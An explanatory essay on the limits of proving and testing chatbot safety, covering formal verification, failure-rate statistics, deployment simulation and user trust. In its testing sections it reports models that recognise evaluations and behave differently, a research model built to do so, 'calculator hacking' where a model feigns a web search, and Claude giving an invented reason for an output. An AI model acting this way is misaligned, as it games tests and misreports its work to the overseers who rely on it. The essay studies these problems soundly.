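Choosing the wrong statement can still do harm. Suppose statement 3 is "You can return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery" and statement 7 is "We cannot refund perishable food". A customer who asks about an unopened cheese and receives statement 3 will probably expect a refund, even though the lawyers wrote that statement. If 10,000 customers write each month and the assistant picks the wrong statement for 2 percent of them, 200 people get the wrong answer each month.

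Unlike the operator of an ordinary chatbot, the shop can list every mistake its assistant could make in a single reply. For each of the ten correct statements, the assistant could send one of nine wrong ones, which makes 90 possible mix-ups, and an employee could review them in an afternoon. Telling a customer to wait for a member of staff when a standard answer would have done wastes only a little time, but wrongly telling someone "Your refund is approved" could cost the shop money.

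The shop can use an ordinary rule to control refund approvals. The software displays an approval message only if the order database shows a delivery in the last 30 days and no perishable goods. The assistant can't approve a refund outside those conditions, as long as the database is accurate and the rule matches the shop's policy.

The drawback is that the chatbot can only tell a customer with an eleventh kind of question to wait for a member of staff. Pérez-Acle measured a similar loss with very simple machines. The crudest safe list, which admits only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in their design, included 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A fixed list also reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. A Woolworths employee wrote the script that contained Olive's remarks about its uncle.

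### Checking each answer

An operator who wants more varied answers can let the model write freely and check each answer before anyone relies on it. Mathematicians and programmers already do this with proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, which check every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. For example, a language model asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite the total as 2(m + n). The proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step passes.

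*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody has to trust the model in this arrangement, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. If the model hallucinates half its proofs, it wastes computing time, but the checker does not accept a false theorem. Checking one answer can also be far easier than checking the model that wrote it. Anyone can quickly test a proposed solution to the 300-switch puzzle, even though finding one might take impossibly long.

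Programmers can use the same approach for code by asking the model to supply a proof with each program and running only the programs whose proofs pass. Pérez-Acle lists this method, called proof-carrying code, among the ways around his theorem. The method rejects safe programs that come without a proof.

The checker can test only the requirements it is given. If a programmer requires only that a sorting program produce a list "in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list passes. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

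Melo and colleagues apply this idea to AI systems generally. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a standard output that passes. The final output therefore always passes the judge's check, however badly the model behaves. The judge can be exact for arithmetic, but for harmful language it is usually another trained model. Melo and colleagues note that Constitutional Classifiers, a filter of this kind from Anthropic, has no provable guarantee.

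Such filters also face a theoretical obstacle. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like Pérez-Acle's self-referring programs, these models were built to make the point. The result rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but a good filter for a particular chatbot may still exist.

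Some proofs about large models are already practical because they concern the software, not the quality of the answers. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, a tool that proves two implementations of the same model are equivalent. It took 11 seconds for a small model and about 350 seconds for one with 12 billion parameters. A check like this might catch some faults in serving software before release, but it would not stop a model from flattering its users, because an equivalent implementation would flatter them too.

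Customers can't normally verify which model answered them. *Sable* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that would let them do so. The provider commits in advance to the exact values of a model's parameters, the internal numbers it uses to compute answers. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the answer came from those parameters, the customer's prompt and a random seed that the provider did not choose. Earlier systems produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes per answer. A customer could use such a proof to detect an unannounced change of model, but it would not show that the answer was true.

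### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan would combine several of these methods. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable AGI. A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they wrote with Dalrymple and other colleagues, set out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

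For a machine that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, for example, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and how much this varies between patients. The specification might be that the risk of dangerously low blood sugar must stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that the machine's doses keep the risk below that figure for every patient the world model covers. The AI that proposes the doses could be as opaque as a chatbot, as long as a simpler program checked each dose and refused any it could not prove safe.

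This design avoids much of the trouble with the other approaches, because nobody has to judge arbitrary programs or search every input to a large neural network, and "dangerously low blood sugar" has a numerical definition. Melo and colleagues support this general approach. They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, because it is so hard to prove anything about an arbitrary finished model.

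Critics can reasonably object that a safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. If the model leaves out a drug that changes how the body responds to insulin, the patient may be in danger even though the proof is valid. Großmann's drug company example raises the same problem, since a world model can't include a germ that nobody knows about. In the discussion below *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, one commenter wrote that the idea of proving a superintelligent system safe "was always hopeless", and that most researchers in the field had long accepted this.

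Another objection is that proofs take a lot of work to write, although this objection may be getting weaker. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the leading models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof, and researchers in the field now routinely have their results checked by machine. But *PROMISE*, from April 2026, finds that proof-writing with language models is still far from scaling to large verification projects. Making proofs easier to write would make the framework more practical without making its world model more accurate.

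The proposal is most convincing for machines like the insulin device, where doctors can measure the effects that matter and add a safety margin. A general chatbot affects the world mainly through what people do after reading its answers. A world model for it would have to predict how a frightened teenager, a novelist and a pharmacist would each act on the same sentence, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

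## What testing can and cannot rule out

Nobody can prove how a general chatbot will behave, so developers judge it by samples of its behaviour. A tester sends it thousands of messages and counts the failures. If there are none, the tester can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, but can calculate how high it might be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails on a fraction p of messages, and a tester picks n messages independently and at random. Each reply is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

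(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For a hypothetical service that gives a billion answers a day, the limits are:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate | Most failures per day |
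|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Testing is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. If a chatbot gave a harmfully flattering answer once in 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 tests would be about 1 in 22,000. When n tests show no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the tester spots every failure. If a grading program misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

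In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show that safety-critical software is reliable enough. A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Chatbots can be tested faster, because they answer in seconds and a developer can run many copies at once, but three billion tests at a million a day would still take more than eight years.

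### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A tester can learn more from each message by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the message's elicitation probability, the share of replies that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered the message many times. Two messages may both get a safe reply the first time, even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply and the other a 1 in 10 billion chance. If the tester is looking for one exact harmful text, they can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to write it.

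The team found that the highest elicitation probability in a collection of messages tends to grow in a regular way with the size of the collection. In an invented example:

| Messages | Highest elicitation probability, p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 |

Here −ln p falls by a third each time the number of messages grows tenfold. A tester with 1,000 messages can measure the first two rows and calculate the others. More exactly, the researchers give each message the score −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, and extend the line to larger numbers of messages. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line but does not guarantee one.

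To check a method for forecasting risk across many requests from a small sample, researchers generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from a small part of the collection, and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the risk from the most dangerous request, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated this risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. With a tenfold error, a developer who expects one failure a month could see ten, but the forecast may still be useful to a developer who would otherwise have only a clean test result.

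The team also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single message is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many messages.

The experiments extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion messages requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also assume that test messages come from the same source as those in real use. The method requires the developer to name the behaviour beforehand, so it would not have helped with the goblins.

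Other researchers estimate how often rare behaviours occur by making them more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes collecting replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighting each according to how likely the real model is to write it. If half of the unsafe version's replies were harmful, and the real model was 10,000 times less likely to write each of those, the real model's rate would be 1 in 20,000. A few hundred replies from the unsafe version might be enough to estimate that rate, while a few hundred ordinary tests would usually find no harmful replies.

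Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours in stages. To study excessively long replies, for example, a tester could find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, search near those prompts for the longest tenth of that group, and repeat. Four stages reach replies so long that only 1 in 10,000 prompts would produce them. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, but the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. The researchers used a formula to pick the tokens in their prompts, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

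### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three requires tests that are independent of each other and drawn from the same source as real messages. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and has a program produce 100 variants of each. If all the variants of a question succeed or fail together, the 10,000 tests give only as much information as 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent.

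A properly random sample can miss a failure that affects a small group. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a person in crisis, and the chatbot mishandles a fifth of these. A random sample of 10,000 messages would have an 82 percent chance of showing no failure, but a service with a billion answers a day would mishandle 20,000 such messages daily. Testing messages from people in crisis separately would expose the problem almost at once, but the tester would need to know that this group was worth testing.

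OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use more closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate its forecasts were.

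When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right 54 percent of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

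The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in users' questions between these releases were too small to cause the worst misses.

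That result covers a few months of ordinary chat, so it offers less reassurance about new uses. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a paper on what makes a language model's claims trustworthy, observes that new environments keep arising, so any released model always works partly outside the conditions it learned from. Williams and colleagues themselves warn that new tools or abilities could bring out failures that old conversations would not. Sample size is also a problem, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

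Strictly speaking, every update to the system resets the count of clean tests to zero. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude's replies short passed weeks of testing but still made Claude worse at coding. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt during that time may explain some of the variation. To reuse old test results, a developer needs a reason to think the update doesn't affect them, such as a proof that the new serving software is equivalent to the old.

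### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a poor guide to real use if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently in each. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Often the format showed that a record came from a test, such as a question worded like an exam or a request for a file called solution.py.

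*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a wider mixture of tests and real conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. But the models were asked directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer that question correctly may not think about it unprompted.

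Suppose a chatbot behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 98.9 percent of 10,000 tests, only the other 110 provide information about its behaviour in real use, and the rule of three gives a limit of 2.7 percent instead of 0.03 percent. With simulated conversations, OpenAI's model recognised at most about 14 percent as tests, which is 2.6 times the rate for real conversations. Recognition at that 14 percent rate would raise the limit only to about 0.035 percent.

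*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model, built for research, whose replies contain a certain marker more often when it appears to be under evaluation. When the researchers added a note saying that the situation was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. A network can therefore behave differently when tested. But nobody has shown that ordinary chatbots change their behaviour so completely, and a model built to do this does not show how often others do.

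A model that behaves differently under test is not necessarily hiding a plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be more sycophantic made them appear better at detecting signs of a test. It also reports that strengthening internal patterns linked to sycophancy had a similar effect to strengthening patterns linked to scheming. A model might therefore be giving researchers what they seem to want. The motive makes no difference to the rule of three, because in either case the test results are weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

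Developers can check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it writes that it thinks it is in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam made such remarks about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use. The exception was a set of attempts to make Beam break its rules, where it sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

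### Arvan's argument

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing could be enough. He summarises a proof from his paper in the journal AI & Society.

He begins with the premise that a language model can encounter far more situations than anyone can test. He calls the number infinite. For a chatbot that accepts messages of limited length, it is finite but too large for the difference to matter here.

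His next premise is that any evidence about a model, whether from its replies or from inside it, comes from a tiny part of those situations. For example, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would use it. Researchers can only simulate such a situation and hope that the results apply to a real one.

Arvan's argument relies mainly on the premise that endlessly many rules fit any finite set of observations. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule 2n, which gives 8 next, but they also fit 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which gives 14. Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules predict the same behaviour before that date. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

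He concludes that researchers can never know whether a model has learned the right rule until it misbehaves. Giving it good goals would not help, because it might have learned a harmful interpretation of them. He adds that a model with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them, so passing tests may only make it seem safe. *The Whirlpool of the Artificial* (2024) similarly claims that people cannot verify whether such systems share their values "either inductively or deductively".

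Philosophers call the problem in Arvan's third premise underdetermination. Nelson Goodman famously illustrated it with the invented word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is green. If that time is still in the future, every one is also grue. People expect the next emerald to be green, but the observations alone do not favour that prediction.

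Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to the language one uses, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. Someone who grew up with the word "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to define green as "grue before that time and bleen afterwards". The premise therefore holds, however many test results one collects.

### Why people still trust bridges

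But the premise applies to everything. A bridge that has carried traffic for 50 years fits the rule "stand until 1 January 2030, then collapse", and an honest cashier fits the rule "be honest until next Tuesday". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) notes that if any theory that fits the data is acceptable, almost any conclusion is possible. If Arvan's argument shows that nobody can reliably judge a chatbot, it shows the same about bridges and cashiers.

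It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI as societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and a model might respond to deterrence only until a certain date.

The objection shows that Arvan asks for too much certainty, but it doesn't show that tests of chatbots are as informative as tests of bridges. Engineers know much more about bridges than that they have stood so far. They have checked in many other structures that the strength of steel depends on things like load, temperature and rust, and nothing they have learned suggests that it depends on the date. A sound beam that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so one heavy test covers all the lighter loads.

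We have much less of this kind of knowledge about chatbots. As the paraphrasing experiments showed, a correct answer to one wording of a question can be weak evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly. Success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easier one either, so a model that can write working code may still miscount the letters in a word.

An employer can draw on long experience of human motives and can trust a new cashier with small sums before large ones. The cashier also has a job to lose. Even so, some people with clean records steal, which is why banks often require two signatures. Chatbots are easier to test than people in one respect, because every copy with the same parameters and settings follows the same learned rule. Testers can therefore run a thousand copies of a chatbot, which they can't do with a cashier.

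The rule of three holds whatever rule the model has learned, even Arvan's lying rule, as long as the next message comes from the same source as the tests. His example works because the date or the model's power has changed, so the new situation no longer resembles the tests. His argument is therefore much stronger against claims about untested conditions than against claims about next week's ordinary questions.

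Knowledge of how chatbots work can also help testers exclude some of the odd rules a model might follow. A released model with fixed parameters has no clock, so it gets the date from the text it receives, unless it can look it up with a tool. A tester can therefore write that it is 1 January 2030. This would catch a model that lies from that date onwards, provided the model treated the date as real. Testing for a rule that applies only once the model has power over humanity would be much harder, because the tester would have to fake that power convincingly.

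The way models are trained also makes some rules more likely than others. Adding "until 1 January 2030" to a rule to be honest earns no extra reward, so a model is unlikely to learn it. "Behave well when someone seems to be checking" is a more realistic danger, because someone usually is checking during training, and behaving well at other times may earn nothing. This argument relies on general knowledge of training, which did not let OpenAI foresee the goblins, so it can suggest that a rule is unlikely but cannot exclude it.

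### Whether looking inside can help

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might give researchers some of the knowledge about chatbots that engineers have about bridges. *The Story So Far* explains that whoever runs a network can see every simulated neuron, every connection and which neurons are active. If researchers understood a chatbot as well as engineers understand a calculator, they could predict its behaviour in situations they had never observed.

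Arvan rejects this because researchers also interpret a model's internals from a finite number of examples. Suppose they find a pattern of activity that is strong whenever the model tells the truth. It may represent honesty, or only honesty on the subjects they happened to choose. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers should combine interpretability tools with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. That is a sensible response, and it means that interpretability can't replace testing.

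But Arvan's objection does not cover every kind of internal evidence. The proof about the calculator, for example, covers sums nobody has tried. Researchers can also change a pattern inside a model and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o. Underdetermination does not prevent people from understanding a trained network as well as they understand a bridge, even if neither understanding is ever certain.

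Present methods fall far short of that, even for short prompts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes a growing debate among experts about whether it is worth trying to trace behaviour to particular neurons and circuits.

A more modest use is to improve the tests. Li and colleagues cite a finding that changing the internal patterns linked to test awareness can change a model's behaviour on safety questions. A developer could weaken those patterns and repeat the 10,000 tests. If failures appeared, the earlier clean result would have been misleading. If none appeared, the developer would have more reason to trust that result, though the model might still recognise tests in a way the researchers had missed. In the model built for research, internal changes of this kind affected the marker less than telling the model whether it was in a test.

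## How far a user can trust a deployed chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about a refund must decide whether to act on a single answer, because they can't run 10,000 tests on the chatbot first. Jake Moffatt faced this decision after his grandmother died, when he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy actually required travellers to apply before the trip. Moffatt bought the ticket, and Air Canada later turned down his claim.

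A user is justified in trusting an answer if acting on it works out better, on average, than checking it first or doing without it. That depends on how often the chatbot is wrong about this kind of question, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the user would notice it in time, and whether they could undo the damage. Moffatt was unlikely to notice the mistake because nothing in the reply looked wrong, and when the airline refused him it was too late to apply before travelling. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula is usually safer, because a formula that doesn't work tends to show an error message at once and takes a minute to replace. That user could sensibly rely on a chatbot that is wrong one time in five, but not if the formula might add up the wrong column without showing an error, because they could miss the mistake.

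### When a check is worth making

Let p be the error rate, L the loss from an error, d the chance that the user notices an error in time, and r the share of the loss that they can then recover. The average loss per answer is

p × L × (1 − d × r)

Suppose a chatbot gets 2 percent of refund questions wrong, and each wrong answer costs the user £500. If the user never notices the errors, the average loss is 0.02 × £500, or £10 per answer. If the user notices 60 percent of the errors in time and recovers 90 percent of the money in those cases, the average loss falls to £4.60.

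Now suppose that a user who would otherwise notice nothing can phone the airline before buying. The call takes £3 worth of time and catches 90 percent of errors, so the average loss from errors drops from £10 to £1, and the total cost is £4. For smaller losses the call is a waste:

| Loss from an error | Average cost, unchecked | Average cost with a £3 check |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £1 | £3.10 |
| £500 | £10 | £4 |
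| £5,000 | £100 | £13 |

On average, the call saves more than it costs when 0.9 × p × L is more than £3. At a 2 percent error rate, that is true for any loss above about £167. Someone who would be unable to pay the rent after a £150 mistake still has a good reason to phone.

The 90 percent figure is based on the assumption that the check doesn't depend on the chatbot. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is easier than making a phone call but may catch far fewer errors, because a model that has learned a wrong fact can repeat it every time.

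Most users don't know the error rate. Suppose the traveller thinks it could be either 0.2 percent or 5 percent, with £500 at stake:

| | Error rate 0.2% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | £1 | £25 |
| With the call | £3.10 | £5.50 |

An unnecessary call wastes £2.10, while skipping a necessary one costs £19.50, so the traveller should phone if they think there is more than about a 10 percent chance that the higher rate is correct. Not knowing the rate is a reason to check when the possible loss is large. With only £20 at stake, however, an unchecked answer costs £1 on average even at the higher rate, so the call isn't worth making at either rate.

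A user can narrow the range of likely error rates by checking every answer for a while. If 50 checked answers contain no mistakes, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 6 percent. When a mistake would cost £50, phoning to check breaks even at an error rate of 6.7 percent, so the user could just justify no longer calling. When a mistake would cost £500, the call breaks even at 0.67 percent, and the user would need about 450 checks without a mistake, which is impractical for most people because they don't buy that many plane tickets.

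### An answer, a product and an explanation

Those 50 good answers are evidence about a product, and the product can change. A programmer who had checked Claude Code's work all through February 2026 could not assume the same quality in late April, after Anthropic had changed the program three times. Someone who trusts a product expects it to go on being right about as often as before, and whether it does depends on the company's testing and repairs as well as on the model. A user can also have good reason to trust one answer from an unreliable product, for example if it quotes a rule and the user has found that rule on the official page.

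A company's explanation of a failure needs supporting evidence. Anthropic had some for its explanation of the Thai characters, which stopped when it reversed the change it had blamed, whereas Musk's own post weakened xAI's account of Grok's outburst in July 2025. Companies have an interest in blaming a single mistake that has been fixed, since customers find a repaired bug more reassuring than a badly understood model. Even a correct explanation applies only to the failure in question. Anthropic was right about the Thai characters, but users could not infer from this whether Claude's next answer on tax would be correct.

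### How chatbots handle the news

One of the largest audits of chatbots' everyday answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU worked with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, including the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that had come from their audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They also noted any slant that the assistant had added to its sources.

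The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem, at 31 percent, was sourcing, which includes answers with no source and claims that the cited page did not support, so the 45 percent figure is not an error rate. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20 percent. If a fifth of answers are wrong, the £3 check pays for itself once a mistake would cost more than about £17.

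The products differed widely:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The rate of significant problems varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing. A user who tests a chatbot on settled facts therefore learns little about how it handles breaking news.

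The audit may overstate the problems that ordinary users meet. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people give that instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The judges worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism. The products have also changed a lot since mid-2025, and they were already improving then. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37 percent of answers had a significant problem, down from 51 percent in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether the improvement has lasted.

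Readers would have had trouble noticing many of the mistakes. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting and linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer. A link makes an answer look reliable, but readers have to open it to check whether it supports the answer. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first study.

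Many people say they trust such answers completely, although no product in the audit justified complete trust. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People may act differently when £500 is at stake, so the survey doesn't show how many would skip an important check.

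### Warnings that carry information

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so users can't use it to decide which ones to check. At most, it can correct a user's belief that the error rate is close to zero.

A warning that appears only on doubtful answers could be much more useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, each answer has £500 at stake, and the software flags 100 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 16 percent among flagged answers and 0.44 percent among the other 900, which is below the 0.67 percent at which a £3 check breaks even. A user who checks only the flagged answers pays an average of £3.10 per answer, including the cost of the remaining errors, compared with £4 for checking everything and £10 for checking nothing.

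This works only if the flags are good at picking out wrong answers. If the software flagged 100 answers at random, they would contain about two of the 20 wrong ones, and a user who relied on the flags would miss nearly all the mistakes. The calculation also assumes that users act on the flags. They are less likely to do so if most of the flagged answers they have checked turned out to be right, and even in the favourable example above, 84 of the 100 flagged answers were right.

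### What to do about a strange answer

Users can rarely establish why a chatbot behaved oddly, but the symptom often suggests a sensible response:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Stray foreign characters, gibberish or a sudden drop in quality | Fault in the serving software | Stop relying on it for now, report it, look for a notice from the company |
| Different answers to the same question | Sampling or rounding, often on an uncertain point | Treat the point as unsettled and check it elsewhere |
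| A precise date, quotation or court case that nobody can find | A guess at a missing fact | Discard it unless a source turns up |
| Agreement with whatever the user says | A habit from training | Ask again without revealing a view, or ask a person |
| Confusion or an odd tone late in a long conversation | Drift, or an early mistake carried forward | Start a new conversation with all the requirements in the first message |
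| An action nobody asked for | A misread task, with too much access | Stop the program, withdraw its access, read the log |

The second column is only a guess, but the third is useful even when the guess is wrong.

A chatbot may not be able to explain accurately what went wrong when a user asks it. Claude's story about carrying the one when it added 36 and 59 already gave reason for doubt, and Anthropic has since tested more directly whether models can detect what is happening inside them. Brinsa's *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* describes experiments from October 2025 in which researchers planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model noticed. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, noticed about 20 percent of the time.

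In another experiment, the researchers forced the word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, where it made no sense. When they asked about it, Claude typically apologised and called it an accident. They then inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, as if it had been thinking of bread all along, and asked again. This time Claude said it had meant to use the word and had been thinking of a certain short story.

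The explanation changed when the internal activity changed, so the model was not simply inventing a plausible explanation from the text on the screen. This counts in favour of its self-reports. But the short story mentioned in the second explanation did not exist, and a user reading that explanation could not have known.

A chatbot often lacks the information needed to explain its behavior. The Thai characters came from the configuration of servers that Claude could not inspect, and a user's conversation with ChatGPT contained nothing about which rewards had taught it to mention goblins. A model will usually produce a reason when someone asks for one, and a sycophantic model may agree with whatever reason the user suggests. Users learn more by asking for something they can verify, such as the page a claim came from. If the chatbot has been running commands, the software's log is better evidence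 of what it did than the model's summary.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and won in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

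The airline also pointed out that its website gave the correct policy on another page. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the tribunal was not persuaded that Moffatt should have trusted that page more than the chatbot, since Air Canada had put both on its site. So a company can't count on customers to make the £3 check just because it has published the right answer elsewhere.

Moffatt's case has limited weight as a precedent because it came from a small claims tribunal in Canada, and American courts don't have to follow it. But the tribunal needed hardly any new law about AI to find negligent misrepresentation. That finding depends on long-established questions, such as whether the company took reasonable care and whether the customer reasonably relied on what it told him.

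A disclaimer is one of several facts that matter in such a case. According to Mondaq, a general warning may count for less if the company puts the chatbot in its official app, gives it access to the customer's account, lets it answer in unqualified language, and makes staff hard to reach. Customers have much less reason to rely on a chatbot that looks up office hours on a public page than on one that greets them by name and states their payment deadline.

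A chatbot can also cause a loss without writing anything false. Suppose a customer types "That transfer was not mine" and gets a polite, accurate reply, but the message never reaches the bank's fraud team. Under the American rule Regulation E, a customer's notice of an error in an electronic transfer can start a procedure the bank must follow, but whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content and the bank's terms. For billing errors on credit accounts, Regulation Z generally requires written notice, sent to a designated address within 60 days. A customer who believes the chatbot has opened a dispute could easily miss that deadline, and measures of hallucination would not count the failure. It is therefore safer to report a disputed payment through the bank's official channel as well.

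In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, though they normally still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so people could dispute whether a false answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

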